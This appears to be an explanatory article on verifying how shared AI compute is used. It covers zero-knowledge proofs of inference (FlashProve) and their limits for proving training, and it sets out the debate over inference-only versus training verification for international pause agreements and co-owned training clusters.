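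Sampling is much more informative when each proof takes less computation, because the co-owners can check more requests. Ten H100s could prove about 93,000 requests a day, each of 1,024 tokens, whereas ten GPUs using the older method that Cankaya considered could produce only about 1,100 proofs. If the co-owners randomly sampled about 93,000 of a day's requests and every proof succeeded, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.003 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules.

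The software is open source, so each co-owner's experts can read it. The team also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol accepts only true statements and keeps secret what it should. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's warning that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly, so people still need to compare them. The software that produces the protocol's proofs has not been formally verified in this way. A fault in that software shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false answer, but it might reveal something the provider wanted to keep secret.

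### Why proving an answer doesn't prove the training

A FlashProve proof takes existing weights as given and shows that an answer came from the model the operator committed to. The proof would be just as valid if that model had been trained on a different cluster or on forbidden data. A co-owner could therefore receive thousands of valid proofs without learning whether the operator had committed to the right model.

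Training also takes more work to prove than inference. Inference passes data through the model in one direction, while training then passes corrections back through every layer to update the weights. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to a set of weights, but the weights stay fixed during inference, so one commitment can cover roughly 16 million requests. In training, the weights change at every step. If each of 100,000 steps needed its own commitment at that speed, the commitments alone would take one machine more than seven years.

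FlashProve would be most useful after the co-owners had established by other means which weights the run produced. A member using the joint model remotely could then check that the operator hadn't replaced it, provided the commitment was to those weights. The enclave system from Schnabl and colleagues has the same purpose but relies on the enclave's maker.

### The argument over checking inference first

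Anthropic suggests that proofs of this kind could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. Some researchers who debate such rules want to develop checks on inference before checks on training. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is the best-known plan of this sort. In its scenario, countries agree to slow AI development drastically.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification, which aims to show that the monitored computers do nothing except run permitted models, from training verification, which checks that a training run obeys agreed restrictions, such as a limit on its total computing. Inference-only verification could combine sampled recomputation or zero-knowledge proofs with measures to account for undeclared computing. Lui writes that training verification is arguably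 harder but would let some training continue, while an inference-only rule would support a complete pause.

If the aim is a pause, the case for starting with inference is fairly strong, because any training breaks the rule and the verifier doesn't have to judge whether a particular run is acceptable. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published by Amodo, which works on such checks, lists "only being used for inference and not training" among the claims that verification could support. FlashProve also shows that proofs of inference are much further along than proofs of training.

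Governments might impose limits that make training impractical, so that they don't have to check every workload. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* discusses wiping the computers' memory every few minutes, so that new versions of a model disappear before anyone can finish copying them. It also considers recomputing outputs precisely enough that almost no data could be hidden in them. Either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and the paper's author guesses that developers would need at least a year to adapt. Governments could use that time to build better verification.

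Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only checks, but doesn't call them useless or say that everyone should turn to training instead. The choice affects which agreements will be possible later. If negotiators can detect only whether training is happening, they can offer a ban on training but not a rule that permits some runs and forbids others.

The tools for a pause aren't ready either. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification would allow the data centres to reopen, so inference checks are valuable to countries that would otherwise have to turn off a useful service.

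### The order for a cluster bought to train models

Co-owners of a training cluster paid for it so they could train models, so a check that treats all training as a violation would raise an alarm whenever the cluster was used as intended. Wiping its memory every few minutes would be even worse, because long runs need saved weights to recover from breakdowns.

Their situation is closer to "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which the AI Futures Project considers a possible competitor to its own *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026). An international project would develop frontier AI, and governments would keep every other project well behind it. Larsen wants someone to work out this plan as concretely as Plan A. The project's members would need to verify training from the beginning, because training would be its purpose.

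For these owners, a training transcript with replayed samples is the most practical place to start, even though published tests have gone no further than fine-tuning and models with 14 billion weights. The owners can decide before the first run what to save, which hashes to publish and who picks the samples, but they can't go back and make a missing commitment later.

Inference checks would suit any part of the cluster that the owners reserved for running finished models. But reinforcement learning mixes running a model with training it, because the model has to generate many answers before it can learn from them. A proof that the right model produced those answers wouldn't show whether someone later used them for training.

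If the owners stopped training during a dispute but kept the joint model available, the right check would be an inference-only check. It would have to last as long as the dispute, because the machine could return to training very quickly. Larsen reports that Tom Davidson makes a similar criticism of Plan A, comparing computing power held back from AI research to "dry tinder".
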